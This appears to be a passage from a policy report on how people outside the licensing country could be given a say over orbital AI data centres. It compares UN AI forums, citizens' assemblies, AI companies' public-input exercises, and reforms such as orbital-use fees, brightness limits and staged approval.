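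A more serious problem for outsiders is that Ostrom's principle gives a say to users. Törbel's rules of 1483 barred foreigners from the shared pasture even if they bought land in the village. Such clear boundaries helped the villagers protect the grass, partly by keeping other people out. If SpaceX, Amazon and China's operators agreed on limits that kept orbit safe for satellites, they would satisfy much of Ostrom's account, but the resident of Inuvik could still lose her dark sky. The wider participation that *Space Sustainability* calls for may be fair, but Ostrom's villages are not evidence that it would make the arrangement last.

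The table compares the international regimes with the present rules for orbit, where ITU votes cover only radio.

| | Who votes? | Who pays? | Who can object? | Can a powerful state leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep seabed | All ISA members in the assembly; 36 in the council, where blocs can block decisions | Members and contractors, with royalties if mining starts | Members and observers at meetings; members and contractors in court | Yes, and the United States never joined |
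| High seas treaty | All members on protected areas; one country on each project | Members, with extra contributions from richer ones | Anyone during consultation; members through the scientific body | Yes, and the United States has not ratified |
| Moon Agreement | Nobody yet, as members have not set up a system for resources | Not settled | Members, by asking for consultations | Yes, and the main space powers never joined |
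| Orbit | The authorising state alone on each project; ITU members on radio rules | Operators pay fees; outsiders bear losses such as a brighter sky without payment | Whoever the authorising state's law allows; other governments through the ITU or the Outer Space Treaty | Yes, with a year's notice, but it can also stay and block new limits |

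## Do the new AI forums and citizens' panels speak for outsiders?

Every country can now send a delegation to a yearly UN meeting about AI, and since 2023 AI companies have asked thousands of ordinary people how their models should behave. Either might seem to give a resident of Inuvik a better chance of being heard than the FCC or the ITU does.

### Which countries take part

In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General looked at seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, such as the declaration governments signed at the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that were party to none of the seven, while only the G7 countries were party to all of them. A UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* warned that most people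 could have AI's effects imposed on them "without their having any say in the decisions for doing so".

The count left out three UN texts on AI that nearly every country had supported, so it somewhat overstated the exclusion. It is also out of date. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of these countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before.

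### What the UN bodies can do

The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 (*Terms of reference and modalities*, 2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals and do not represent their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Guterres picked them from over 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and they elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs. Two members are American, and one is from Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people (IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists the nominees).

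The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The resolution that created them had passed by consensus six months earlier, so the American position seems to have hardened.

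The panel writes one report a year, plus shorter briefs on topics it chooses. Its reports must be "non-prescriptive", so it can describe the likely effects of a policy but cannot recommend one. It also has to leave out military uses of AI. Its remit is otherwise broad and would probably allow a brief on the effects of orbital data centres. That brief would give outsiders an assessment from scientists who do not work for the applicant, and the UN could not edit it, though the FCC could still ignore it.

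The Dialogue has even less power, although far more countries take part. It lasts at most two days a year. If each of the 163 delegations in Geneva had spoken for five minutes, they would have needed more than 13 hours, before any of the roughly 1,000 companies, universities and campaign groups spoke. The two co-chairs draft a closing summary, and governments do not vote on it.

Infrastructure appears in the July summary as something poorer countries lack. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw agreement that gaps in computing power, connectivity and skills shape which countries can benefit from AI. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports calls for more investment in all three.

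Outsiders do not necessarily want less building. The government of a country with hardly any data centres may worry much more about missing out on AI than about the night sky. In a forum where every country speaks, delegates may well ask for faster expansion, as long as some of it happens at home, so the resident of Inuvik might find few allies there.

The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, could matter more. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. A country that wants decisions about expanding AI infrastructure on the UN's agenda could raise them in those consultations. The General Assembly may decide during its 2027–28 session whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

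### Smaller groups: Paris, Evian and Shenzhen

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, is a joint declaration by governments and companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four research and safety groups. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom were on the list by the next day, and two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. SpaceX was not on either of the early lists.

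The signatories promise to work on common ways of testing advanced models, to share warnings about serious incidents, and to build in ways of shutting models down. They set no shared limits on risk. One passage could help outsiders. In the full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". Canada signed, so the resident's government could quote that line to other signatories. But the declaration is about models and does not mention data centres, electricity or satellites.

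AI infrastructure came up at the G7 summit in Evian in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. France brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners. This widened the group beyond the G7 but left out most of the 118 countries in the 2024 count.

The United States and China, the two governments with the most influence over AI's growth, also talk to each other directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details.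 An agreement between them could slow or speed up expansion more than anything the UN has planned. Nearly four in five of the world's people live outside the two countries and have no government in those talks.

### A global framework within a year?

On 23 November, two days before the FCC licensed Starmind, Guterres closed an AI safety summit in Barbados by asking countries to negotiate a global framework for managing AI risks. He wants it within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he also said countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it.

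A year is very little time, given that the UN's scientific panel, which has no power over anyone, presented its first findings almost 22 months after the UN decided to create it in September 2024. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate. The American vote against the panel suggests that this will be difficult.

The proposed framework would cover how countries test and oversee advanced models. It could slow expansion indirectly, because a company that had to hold back a model until it passed outside tests might need fewer new computers in the meantime. But a company that passed every test could still launch as many satellites as its licence allowed.

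Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states rarely get to give their view on rules that affect them. She wants countries to buy a foreign AI model only if they can cut it off in an emergency. That would give a country power over the service but not over the infrastructure behind it, just as a country that bans Starlink has no power over the satellites.

| Forum | Who sits in it | What it can decide | Does it reach expansion decisions? |
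|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, as individuals | What its reports say | It could study them, but not recommend any |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and other groups | Nothing binding | So far, mainly as a shortage of infrastructure |
| Paris Call | Governments, companies and groups that choose to sign | Voluntary promises | No |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Whatever both accept | Not so far |
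| Guterres's proposed framework | UN members, if they agree to negotiate | Not settled | Only indirectly |

### A lottery for the whole world

In all of these forums, most people depend on a government to speak for them. People can also be represented by a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery. The members claim to speak for others because they resemble the population and have studied the question.

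The Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis tried this worldwide in 2021. Its organisers picked 100 points on the map at random, with more populated areas more likely to be chosen. Local organisations near each point then recruited a few candidates, 675 in total. A second lottery selected 100 of them who roughly matched the world's population in age, sex, education and views on climate change.

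Members met online for 68 hours between October and December, with interpreters, a small payment and help with equipment. This support reached people who would never read an FCC notice. Members presented a first version of their declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, and Guterres praised the project. But governments at the summit had no duty to consider it, and an evaluation led by the political scientist Nicole Curato found that it had little effect on the negotiations.

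Supporters have since formed a coalition for a permanent global citizens' assembly, with backing from Brazil before it hosted the 2025 climate summit. In 2022 Meta worked with Stanford University to use a similar method on a larger scale, bringing together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. That question was much narrower than the climate, and Meta decided what to do with the answers.

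### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants could suggest rules and vote on one another's. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

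About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a model on each, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The two models did equally well on language and maths. The public also had a slight influence on a product, as Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Everyone who took part lived in the United States, and the selection favoured people who already knew something about AI.

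In OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It adopted some changes, left others for later and rejected some.

CIP also runs the Global Dialogues, which are unrelated to the similarly named UN meeting. Since 2024, CIP has regularly surveyed about 1,000 people at a time, from more than 60 countries, about their hopes and fears for AI, and it publishes the data. This project has the widest reach of the group, but CIP recruits participants online, so it misses people without internet access.

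In these projects, both companies asked participants how a model should behave. Neither company asked them whether it should build another data centre, how much electricity it should use or how many satellites would be too many. A person can help decide how a chatbot talks about religion without having any influence over the power station that runs it. Companies could cite such exercises as a sign of public support for AI in general, although they never asked participants about its growth.

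The difference has practical causes. Most people can say which of four answers they prefer after a minute's thought, but judging a satellite constellation requires learning about debris, the atmosphere and the alternatives on the ground. Companies also keep their building plans from competitors. But citizens' assemblies have handled questions as hard as abortion law and climate policy when organisers gave them several weekends and good evidence. The FCC's public file on Starmind would give a panel enough to start with.

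### How many seats would the Arctic get?

Suppose organisers drew a panel of 1,000 people entirely at random from the world's 8.2 billion, and everyone they picked agreed to take part. If the world were evenly split on Starmind, the panel's result would fall within about 3 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

Population size hardly affects this margin of error, so a panel of 1,000 can measure opinion in one country or the whole world about equally well.

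It does much worse at including small groups. Roughly 4 million people live in the Arctic, where the rings of satellites would stay in view longest. The chance that none of them gets a seat is

(1 − 4 million / 8.2 billion)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

So the panel would probably give a good estimate of world opinion without including anyone from the region with the most to lose.

| Panel size | Margin for an even split | Average Arctic seats | Chance of no Arctic seat |
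|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 0.5 | 61% |
| 6,000 | 1.3 points | 2.9 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 4.9 | 1% |

A panel the size of Meta's would very likely include someone from the Arctic, but two or three people could easily go unnoticed among 6,000. Inuvik has about 3,100 residents, so a panel would need more than 2.6 million members to include one of them on average.

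Organisers can fix this with a quota, for example by reserving 50 of the 1,000 seats for the Arctic and filling them by a separate lottery. An Arctic resident would then have a 1 in 80,000 chance of a seat, against about 1 in 8.6 million for anyone else. If every member's vote counted equally, the Arctic would have 5% of the votes with 0.05% of the world's people. People who think votes should be proportional to stake might welcome that, but a farmer in Bangladesh, where floods are a bigger concern than starlight, could reasonably object.

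If organisers only want to measure world opinion, they can correct for the quota by giving each Arctic member's answers about a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary member's. The margin of error then rises only from 3.1 to 3.2 points. Arctic members can still speak as often as anyone else, which may matter more than their votes in a panel that deliberates before voting.

Each added quota leaves fewer seats for everyone else. Twenty quotas of 50 would use up every seat, and astronomers, islanders, fishing communities and people beneath re-entry paths could all ask for one. Fifty people are also too few to measure opinion within a group, since the margin of error for an even split is about 14 percentage points. The Arctic also contains different groups. About half of its people live in Russia and about a tenth are Indigenous, so a lottery for 50 seats would give around 25 to people in Russia,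 who might not feel free to criticise their government, and around five to Indigenous people.

Somebody also has to choose which groups get quotas, and so has to decide who counts as affected, which a lottery was supposed to avoid. For example, an organiser who sets a quota for people near the poles has already judged that the night sky matters. Setting one for towns near planned data centres likewise assumes that relief on the ground matters.

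Low acceptance rates can also make citizens' assemblies unrepresentative. Often fewer than one in twenty of those invited accept, and they tend to be more educated and more interested in politics than the rest. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that fills quotas from the volunteers while keeping their chances of selection as equal as possible. The method corrects for traits that organisers measure, such as age or schooling, but not for traits they didn't ask about, such as how strongly volunteers distrust AI companies.

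### Can AI stand in for the people who are missing?

AI might offer a way around the limit on seats, because millions of people could send in comments if software read them. There is better evidence that AI can summarise what people have said than that it can predict what they would say.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator at Google DeepMind in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of small British groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements it predicted the whole group would support, the members criticised the best one, and the system revised it. The experiments involved more than 5,000 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided than they began. The human mediators were other participants, so the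 study does not show that the system could beat a professional. It suggests that software can help many groups at once find a shared position without ignoring the minority.

Predicting people's opinions without asking them is riskier. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer a survey as if it were thousands of particular Americans. Its answers were close to those of the real respondents on average but varied too little, and the same instructions gave different results three months later. A model whose answers vary too little would understate disagreement, which is what outsiders need others to notice.

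The results are weaker still for people outside rich countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues compared a model's answers with survey responses from many countries. The model's answers were closest to responses from the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers told the model to answer as someone from a particular country, its answers shifted, but sometimes towards a stereotype.

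Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these studies, but in a brief published on 22 November 2026, the UN's scientific panel found that AI models still perform far worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles (allAfrica). Predictions are likely to be poorest for the people whom existing institutions already miss.

AI models simulate people's answers much more accurately when they have more information about them. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built AI agents based on the interviews. The agents matched participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Organisers could use such agents to test how a question comes across or to look for objections they had missed. But anyone who has interviewed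 a resident of Inuvik for two hours already knows what she thinks and could report her views directly.

Even a perfect prediction of her views would be only hypothetical consent, because she would have had no chance to learn more, change her mind or refuse to answer, and she may value that chance. If an AI company supplied the model, the company would also be reporting public opinion on its own expansion.

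### Do governments have to listen?

The main objection to citizens' panels is that they have no authority, so whoever sets them up can ignore their proposals. France's climate convention is the usual example. In 2019 Macron promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The convention's 150 members made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, and his government weakened many of the others. At their last meeting, the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

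Some governments have made firmer commitments to citizens' panels. When Ireland's parliament set up a citizens' assembly in 2016, it required the government to respond to each recommendation. The assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legal access to abortion, a subject politicians had avoided for years. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal and the government called a referendum, in which 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban.

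In 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium, which has about 80,000 people, permanently required its parliament to respond to citizens' assemblies. A standing council of 24 citizens chooses topics for the assemblies, whose members are drawn by lottery. The parliament must debate the recommendations with assembly members and give reasons for any it rejects.

Some democrats oppose giving a panel more power than that. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) that following an assembly's advice would mean asking everyone else to defer blindly. Its members may resemble the public at first, but after weeks of study they often no longer think like it. Irish voters did not simply defer in 2024, when they rejected two constitutional amendments that grew out of a later assembly on gender equality, though the government had changed the wording. A duty to give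 reasons largely avoids Lafont's objection, because people whom voters can remove still make the final decision.

These examples are harder to repeat across borders. An Irish minister who ignored an Irish assembly risked losing the votes of people much like its members. A global panel on Starmind would address an American agency, the FCC, and more than 95% of the people the panel spoke for could not vote in the United States. The panel could file a comment, but the FCC would probably set aside anything about the night sky.

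## Which reforms would give outsiders more say, and what would they cost?

A citizens' panel could influence the FCC only if the agency had a duty to act on the panel's advice, or at least to respond to it. Several proposed reforms would add such duties to the licensing process. Others would limit what a licence can allow or make operators pay for the harm they cause.

### One review for every orbital data centre

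In their July petition, DarkSky International, Environment America, and PEER asked for a joint study and a pause on new licences until the study was finished. It would compare alternatives, such as fewer or dimmer satellites, and add up the effects of every constellation. Later applications would need to cover only their new elements, because US law lets an agency rely on a joint study for five years unless circumstances change substantially.

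Other agencies have used joint studies. The petitioners cite a 2024 study of solar power plants across eleven western states and a 2023 study of NASA's plan to bring samples back from Mars. These examples show that such studies are practical, though not that they led to better decisions.

The FCC has exempted satellite licensing from environmental review, so Congress or a court would probably have to order the study. TechFreedom, a think tank that supports the exemption, argues that other agencies, above all the FAA, are better placed to handle environmental effects. But the FAA has proposed waiving environmental laws for launches. Congress could instead ask NASA or the National Academies of Sciences to do the study and require the FCC to respond to it.

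The proposed pause on new licences would also hold back Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space while SpaceX, which already has its licence, went ahead with the largest constellation. Designs change so quickly that a two-year study could be out of date when it appeared. SpaceX's figure for the area of each satellite rose from 800 to as much as 1,500 square metres within months.

### Approval in stages

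Staged approval accounts for changing designs by testing real satellites. A regulator could license 1,000, measure their effects, and allow more only if they met limits it had set in advance. The FCC approved second-generation Starlink in two batches of 7,500 but did not require the first batch to pass a brightness test. Starcloud has offered to launch in phases and study the effects, but only after the FCC approves its whole constellation. If the results were bad, the FCC would then have to revoke permission, which is much harder than withholding it.

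A small batch of satellites would test some effects better than others. Astronomers could measure the satellites' brightness within weeks. Reliability would take longer to test, and even if none of 1,000 satellites failed, the true failure rate could still be 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean 3,000 dead satellites in a constellation of a million. Effects on the atmosphere would be even harder to test. If each satellite weighed 3 tonnes and lasted five years, 1,000 of them would bring down about 600 tonnes a year, and scientists could learn little from that about the effects of the 600,000 tonnes a year that a million would bring down.

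The early stages would cost SpaceX little, because it already says it will start small and measure what happens. The main change is that a regulator would judge the results instead of the company. Later stages would cost more, because a company cannot easily idle factories that build 200,000 satellites a year while officials study data. Officials may also find it hard to refuse approval once investors have spent billions. Publishing the tests beforehand and giving the regulator 90 days to decide would reduce both problems.

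### Limits on brightness and numbers

Regulators could also set limits that apply to everyone from the start. The International Astronomical Union recommends that a satellite at an altitude of h kilometres, if h is above 550, should be fainter than magnitude

7 + 2.5 log₁₀(h / 550)

At 1,002 km, the top of Starmind's range, the limit is about 7.7. Higher satellites have to be fainter because they cross a telescope's view more slowly and leave more light on each part of the image. The union also asks operators to stay below 600 km, but rings of data centres have to orbit higher than that to get enough sunlight.

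Both recommendations are voluntary. Boley and colleagues report that some operators who once aimed for magnitude 7 now call it unrealistic, and expect data-centre operators to miss that target unless governments set firm requirements.

A limit on the number of satellites is harder to design. Countries would have to divide Hainaut's proposed maximum of about 100,000 between them. An equal split between the UN's 193 members would give each country 518. A split by population would give India about 17,800, the United States about 4,200 and Nauru none. Under either rule, the United States would have to give up more than half of today's Starlink satellites or rent shares from other countries. A limit on the number would also reward companies for building fewer, larger satellites, so a limit on total collision risk or reflected light would work better.

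### What happened to Europe's brightness limit

The European Commission's 2025 proposal for an EU Space Act set a legal threshold of magnitude 7. That December, Denmark, then chairing the talks between member states, circulated a compromise text without the threshold, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). Another law firm, E+H, says the compromise instead requires operators to write a plan for reducing interference, while European standards bodies work out rules on dark coatings and shielding. This leaves room for better technology, but operators would not know what limit to meet until the standards were ready.

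The European Parliament's industry committee backed its own version of the EU Space Act by 72 votes to 1 in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). The committee's version covers light pollution. It would also put a four-year limit, with a one-year renewal, on any decision that a foreign country's rules are good enough for its operators to sell in the EU. That country would have to give European operators access to its own market in return.

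Member states are further from agreement. The EU's space commissioner had hoped for a deal by the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Member states note progress on Space Act*. But on 8 December, SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026) reported that the latest text had failed. The governments therefore seem to have no common position to take into talks with Parliament, and the EU has no brightness limit in force. The Journal of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Faces Legal Questions, U.S. Pushback* (2026) reports that the United States has formally objected to the law and that the governments' own legal advisers have raised concerns.

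Many Europeans worry more about falling behind. In 2025 the United States attempted 181 orbital launches, China 92 and Europe eight, according to Maci's *Space Act europeo, non basta ridurre le regole* (2026). Elena Donazzan, who leads Parliament's work on the law, titled an article on it *Europe must compete in the new space race, not just regulate* (2026). Strict rules that applied only to European operators would do little to protect the sky.

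The EU could have more influence by letting Starlink serve customers there only if its satellites are fainter. If Starlink met that condition by coating its satellites, they would also be fainter over places outside the EU, such as Inuvik in northern Canada.

### Charging for the use of orbit

An orbital-use fee would let companies decide how many satellites are worth launching, but make them take the cost to others into account. The economists Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine proposed one in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry* (2020).

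Each new satellite slightly raises the chance that every other satellite will be hit. Its owner ignores most of that cost because other operators bear it, which makes it what economists call an externality. In a much simplified version of the model, a satellite costs c and earns p a year, the interest rate is r, and each of the S satellites in orbit has a yearly chance ℓ(S) of being destroyed. Companies keep launching until a satellite only just pays for itself:

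p = (r + ℓ(S)) × c

The last satellite also raises the risk to each of the others by ℓ′(S), which costs their owners S × ℓ′(S) × c a year. Charging that amount as a fee makes each company take the loss into account.

For example, let a satellite cost $1 million and earn $150,000 a year, with interest at 5% and a yearly risk of S / 200,000. (The real risk is far lower.)

| | No fee | Fee of $50,000 a year |
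|---|---|---|
| Satellites in orbit | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Yearly chance of losing each one | 10% | 5% |
| Satellites lost per year | 2,000 | 500 |
| Yearly gain after all costs | Zero | $500 million, all paid as fees |

Without the fee, companies keep adding satellites to the orbit until collisions wipe out all the profit. The fee halves the number of satellites and produces a gain of $500 million a year.

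Rao and colleagues used data on satellites and debris to estimate that the best fee would start at about $14,900 per satellite per year in 2020 and reach about $235,000 by 2040. They estimated that this would raise the industry's long-run value from around $600 billion to around $3 trillion. They also warned that cleaning up debris without a fee could encourage companies to launch more.

Their estimate is from before Starlink dominated low Earth orbit. A company that owns most of the satellites in an orbit already bears most of the collision risk it creates there, so the gain from a fee may now be smaller. *Oligopoly competition between satellite constellations will reduce economic welfare from orbit use* models two competing operators and finds that constellations regulated for the public's benefit could raise yearly economic welfare by up to 12%, counting congestion and environmental damage.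 The two results measure different things, but both suggest that companies use orbit badly without regulation.

A fee also works less well near a tipping point. If it is slightly too low, an orbit could pass Lewis's limit for runaway debris before anyone raises the fee. A firm cap on the number of satellites is safer there, and a fee could discourage crowding below that cap.

If the fee rose steadily between the 2020 and 2040 figures, it would be about $34,000 per satellite in 2026 and would raise about $490 million a year from the roughly 14,500 active satellites, or 6 cents for each person in the world. At the 2040 rate, SpaceX would owe $235 billion a year for a million Starmind satellites. It would be unlikely to pay that, because the fee alone for a 100-kilowatt satellite would come to 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, about three times what American factories typically pay for electricity.

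The fee discourages crowding no matter who receives the money, so fairness can decide where it goes. Giving it to the states that authorise satellites would be easiest politically, but they already gain most from the industry. Other operators bear the collision risk and have a claim to some of the money, perhaps through a fund for removing debris. The rest could go to people on the ground, although a fee based on collision risk does not measure their losses. Less than one month's revenue from the fee would cover the $34.8 million that satellites could add to the cost of the LSST survey. A common fund makes more sense than dividing the money among everyone, which would give each person only 6 cents.

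Rao and colleagues' plan requires every launching country to charge the same rate for the same risk, though each could collect its own revenue. If only the United States charged, American operators would launch less and foreign operators could take their place.

### Rights for foreign objectors, and an advocate

The FCC could give people abroad a better chance to be heard at little cost. It could notify other governments of large applications, publish summaries in several languages, allow 90 days for comments and answer the serious ones. The 1991 Espoo Convention already requires something similar for projects such as power stations and pipelines. If a project in a member country might seriously harm a neighbour, that country must notify the neighbour and give the neighbour's public the same chance to comment as its own. Canada belongs to the convention, while the United States signed but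 never ratified it.

The convention has had limited power to change projects. In 2016 its compliance committee found that Britain should have notified other countries about the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant, but construction continued. A rival foreign satellite company, or a government hoping to slow American AI, could also misuse such rights by sending thousands of pages of objections. Comments about the night sky would achieve little unless Congress first widened what the agency may consider.

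Most people abroad would not read the notices anyway. A public advocate could read them on their behalf, with the right to see applicants' data, hire experts, file petitions and go to court. Most American states have a similar office to represent customers when an electricity company wants to raise its prices. *Stipulated settlements, the consumer advocate and utility regulation in Florida* (Littlechild, 2009) found that deals negotiated by Florida's office accounted for most of the value of cuts in customers' bills over about 25 years.

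Electricity customers share an interest in lower bills, but outsiders affected by a satellite constellation disagree with each other. An advocate who fought for dark skies might be working against a town that wanted its data centre moved to orbit. An American official would also answer to American politicians, who could close the office. Hungary created a commissioner for future generations in 2007, then reduced the post's powers and folded it into a general ombudsman's office in 2012. An advocate appointed by several governments would be more independent. One percent of the orbital-use fee would give the advocate about $5 million a year.

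### A social licence

A social licence is a community's continuing acceptance of a project, which it can withdraw even if the project is legal. The term became popular in mining in the late 1990s. *Space Sustainability* argues that businesses that rely heavily on space, such as operators of large communications constellations, should need one.

Mining companies have a strong reason to care about local acceptance. In *Costs of Company-Community Conflict in the Extractive Sector* (2014), Rachel Davis and Daniel Franks estimated that a mining project worth $3–5 billion can lose about $20 million for each week that conflict delays it. People who live near a mine can cause such delays by blocking the road, but people in Inuvik can't physically obstruct a satellite in orbit. A satellite operator would feel pressure mainly from customers, investors, employees and people near its launch sites.

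The idea is also vague, since no one issues the licence and a company can declare that it has one. It would mean more if companies agreed beforehand who would judge them, as the Harvard balloon researchers did when they promised to wait for their advisory committee.

### The case against giving outsiders more say

Every reform that slows a useful project hurts people who would have benefited from it sooner, though they are hard to identify. Supporters of a review seldom calculate whether it would prevent enough harm to justify the delay. If Starmind would be worth $10 billion a year to the world indefinitely, a two-year delay would cost about $19 billion in today's money, at 5% interest. A review that took two years would be worth it only if it were expected to prevent more than $19 billion of harm, for example through a one in ten chance of preventing more than $190 billion.

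The history of satellites supports the case for speed. Corrado, Grassi and colleagues (2023) found in *The macroeconomic spillovers from space activity* that space missions since the 1960s have probably benefited the economy on Earth. Nobody consulted the world before launching the first weather or navigation satellites, and few people could have predicted that they would help farmers manage drought or health workers map malaria risk. If the world had voted in 1960, it might have rejected them. People can foresee the harm a new technology might do long before they can foresee its uses, so early consultation tends to favour refusal.

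The people who take part are also unrepresentative. In *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied the minutes of planning meetings in Massachusetts. More than 60% of those who spoke opposed new housing and about 15% supported it, although voters in the same area had been much more supportive of affordable housing in a referendum. Wider rights to object could give more power to the same kinds of organised groups, and to governments that do not represent their people. Iran's government, for example, would have used a veto over Starlink to keep Iranians offline.

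Countries with strict rules may also lose control over what is launched. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission because they might be too small to track. The FCC later fined Swarm $900,000, so a state can still punish its own companies, but a firm founded in a lenient country would have had little to fear. *Progress and Bottlenecks in Large-Scale Commercial Space Transportation Systems* lists American and Chinese plans for computing in orbit, so if the United States delayed such a project, China might still build one.

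These are good reasons to reject a veto for every country, and strong reasons against an open-ended pause. They are much weaker reasons against making companies publish brightness data, answering comments from abroad or limiting brightness, none of which need take years. Waiting may also do little harm if computing in orbit remains more expensive than on the ground.

### What one country could do alone

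The United States could adopt a joint review, staged approval, a brightness limit, rights for foreign objectors and a public advocate on its own. These reforms would cover most of the orbital data centres proposed so far, because the American companies SpaceX, Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space want a total of about 1.16 million, while China's ADA Space plans 2,800. The EU could set a brightness limit for companies that sell there.

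A worldwide limit on satellite numbers and an orbital-use fee both need agreement between the main launching states. The United States and China could start, since they account for most launches, but other countries would then have no say in the terms.

In the table, 0 means that a reform gives outsiders nothing of that kind, 1 means a little and 2 means a lot. A brightness limit scores low because it protects people without giving them a say, but it might help the resident of Inuvik more than any of the other reforms.

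| Reform | Information | Hearing | Vote or veto | Compensation | Can one state act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint environmental review | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Approval in stages | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Brightness limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, if its market is large or it licenses the operator |
| Worldwide limit on numbers | 0 | 0 | 1, through governments | 1, if countries can rent out their shares | No |
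| Orbital-use fee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 if outsiders receive the money, otherwise 0 | No, or operators elsewhere fill the space |
| Rights for foreign objectors | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Public advocate | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1, if it can negotiate payments | Yes, but one that serves several countries needs agreement |
| Social licence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, if the company offers it | It depends on companies |
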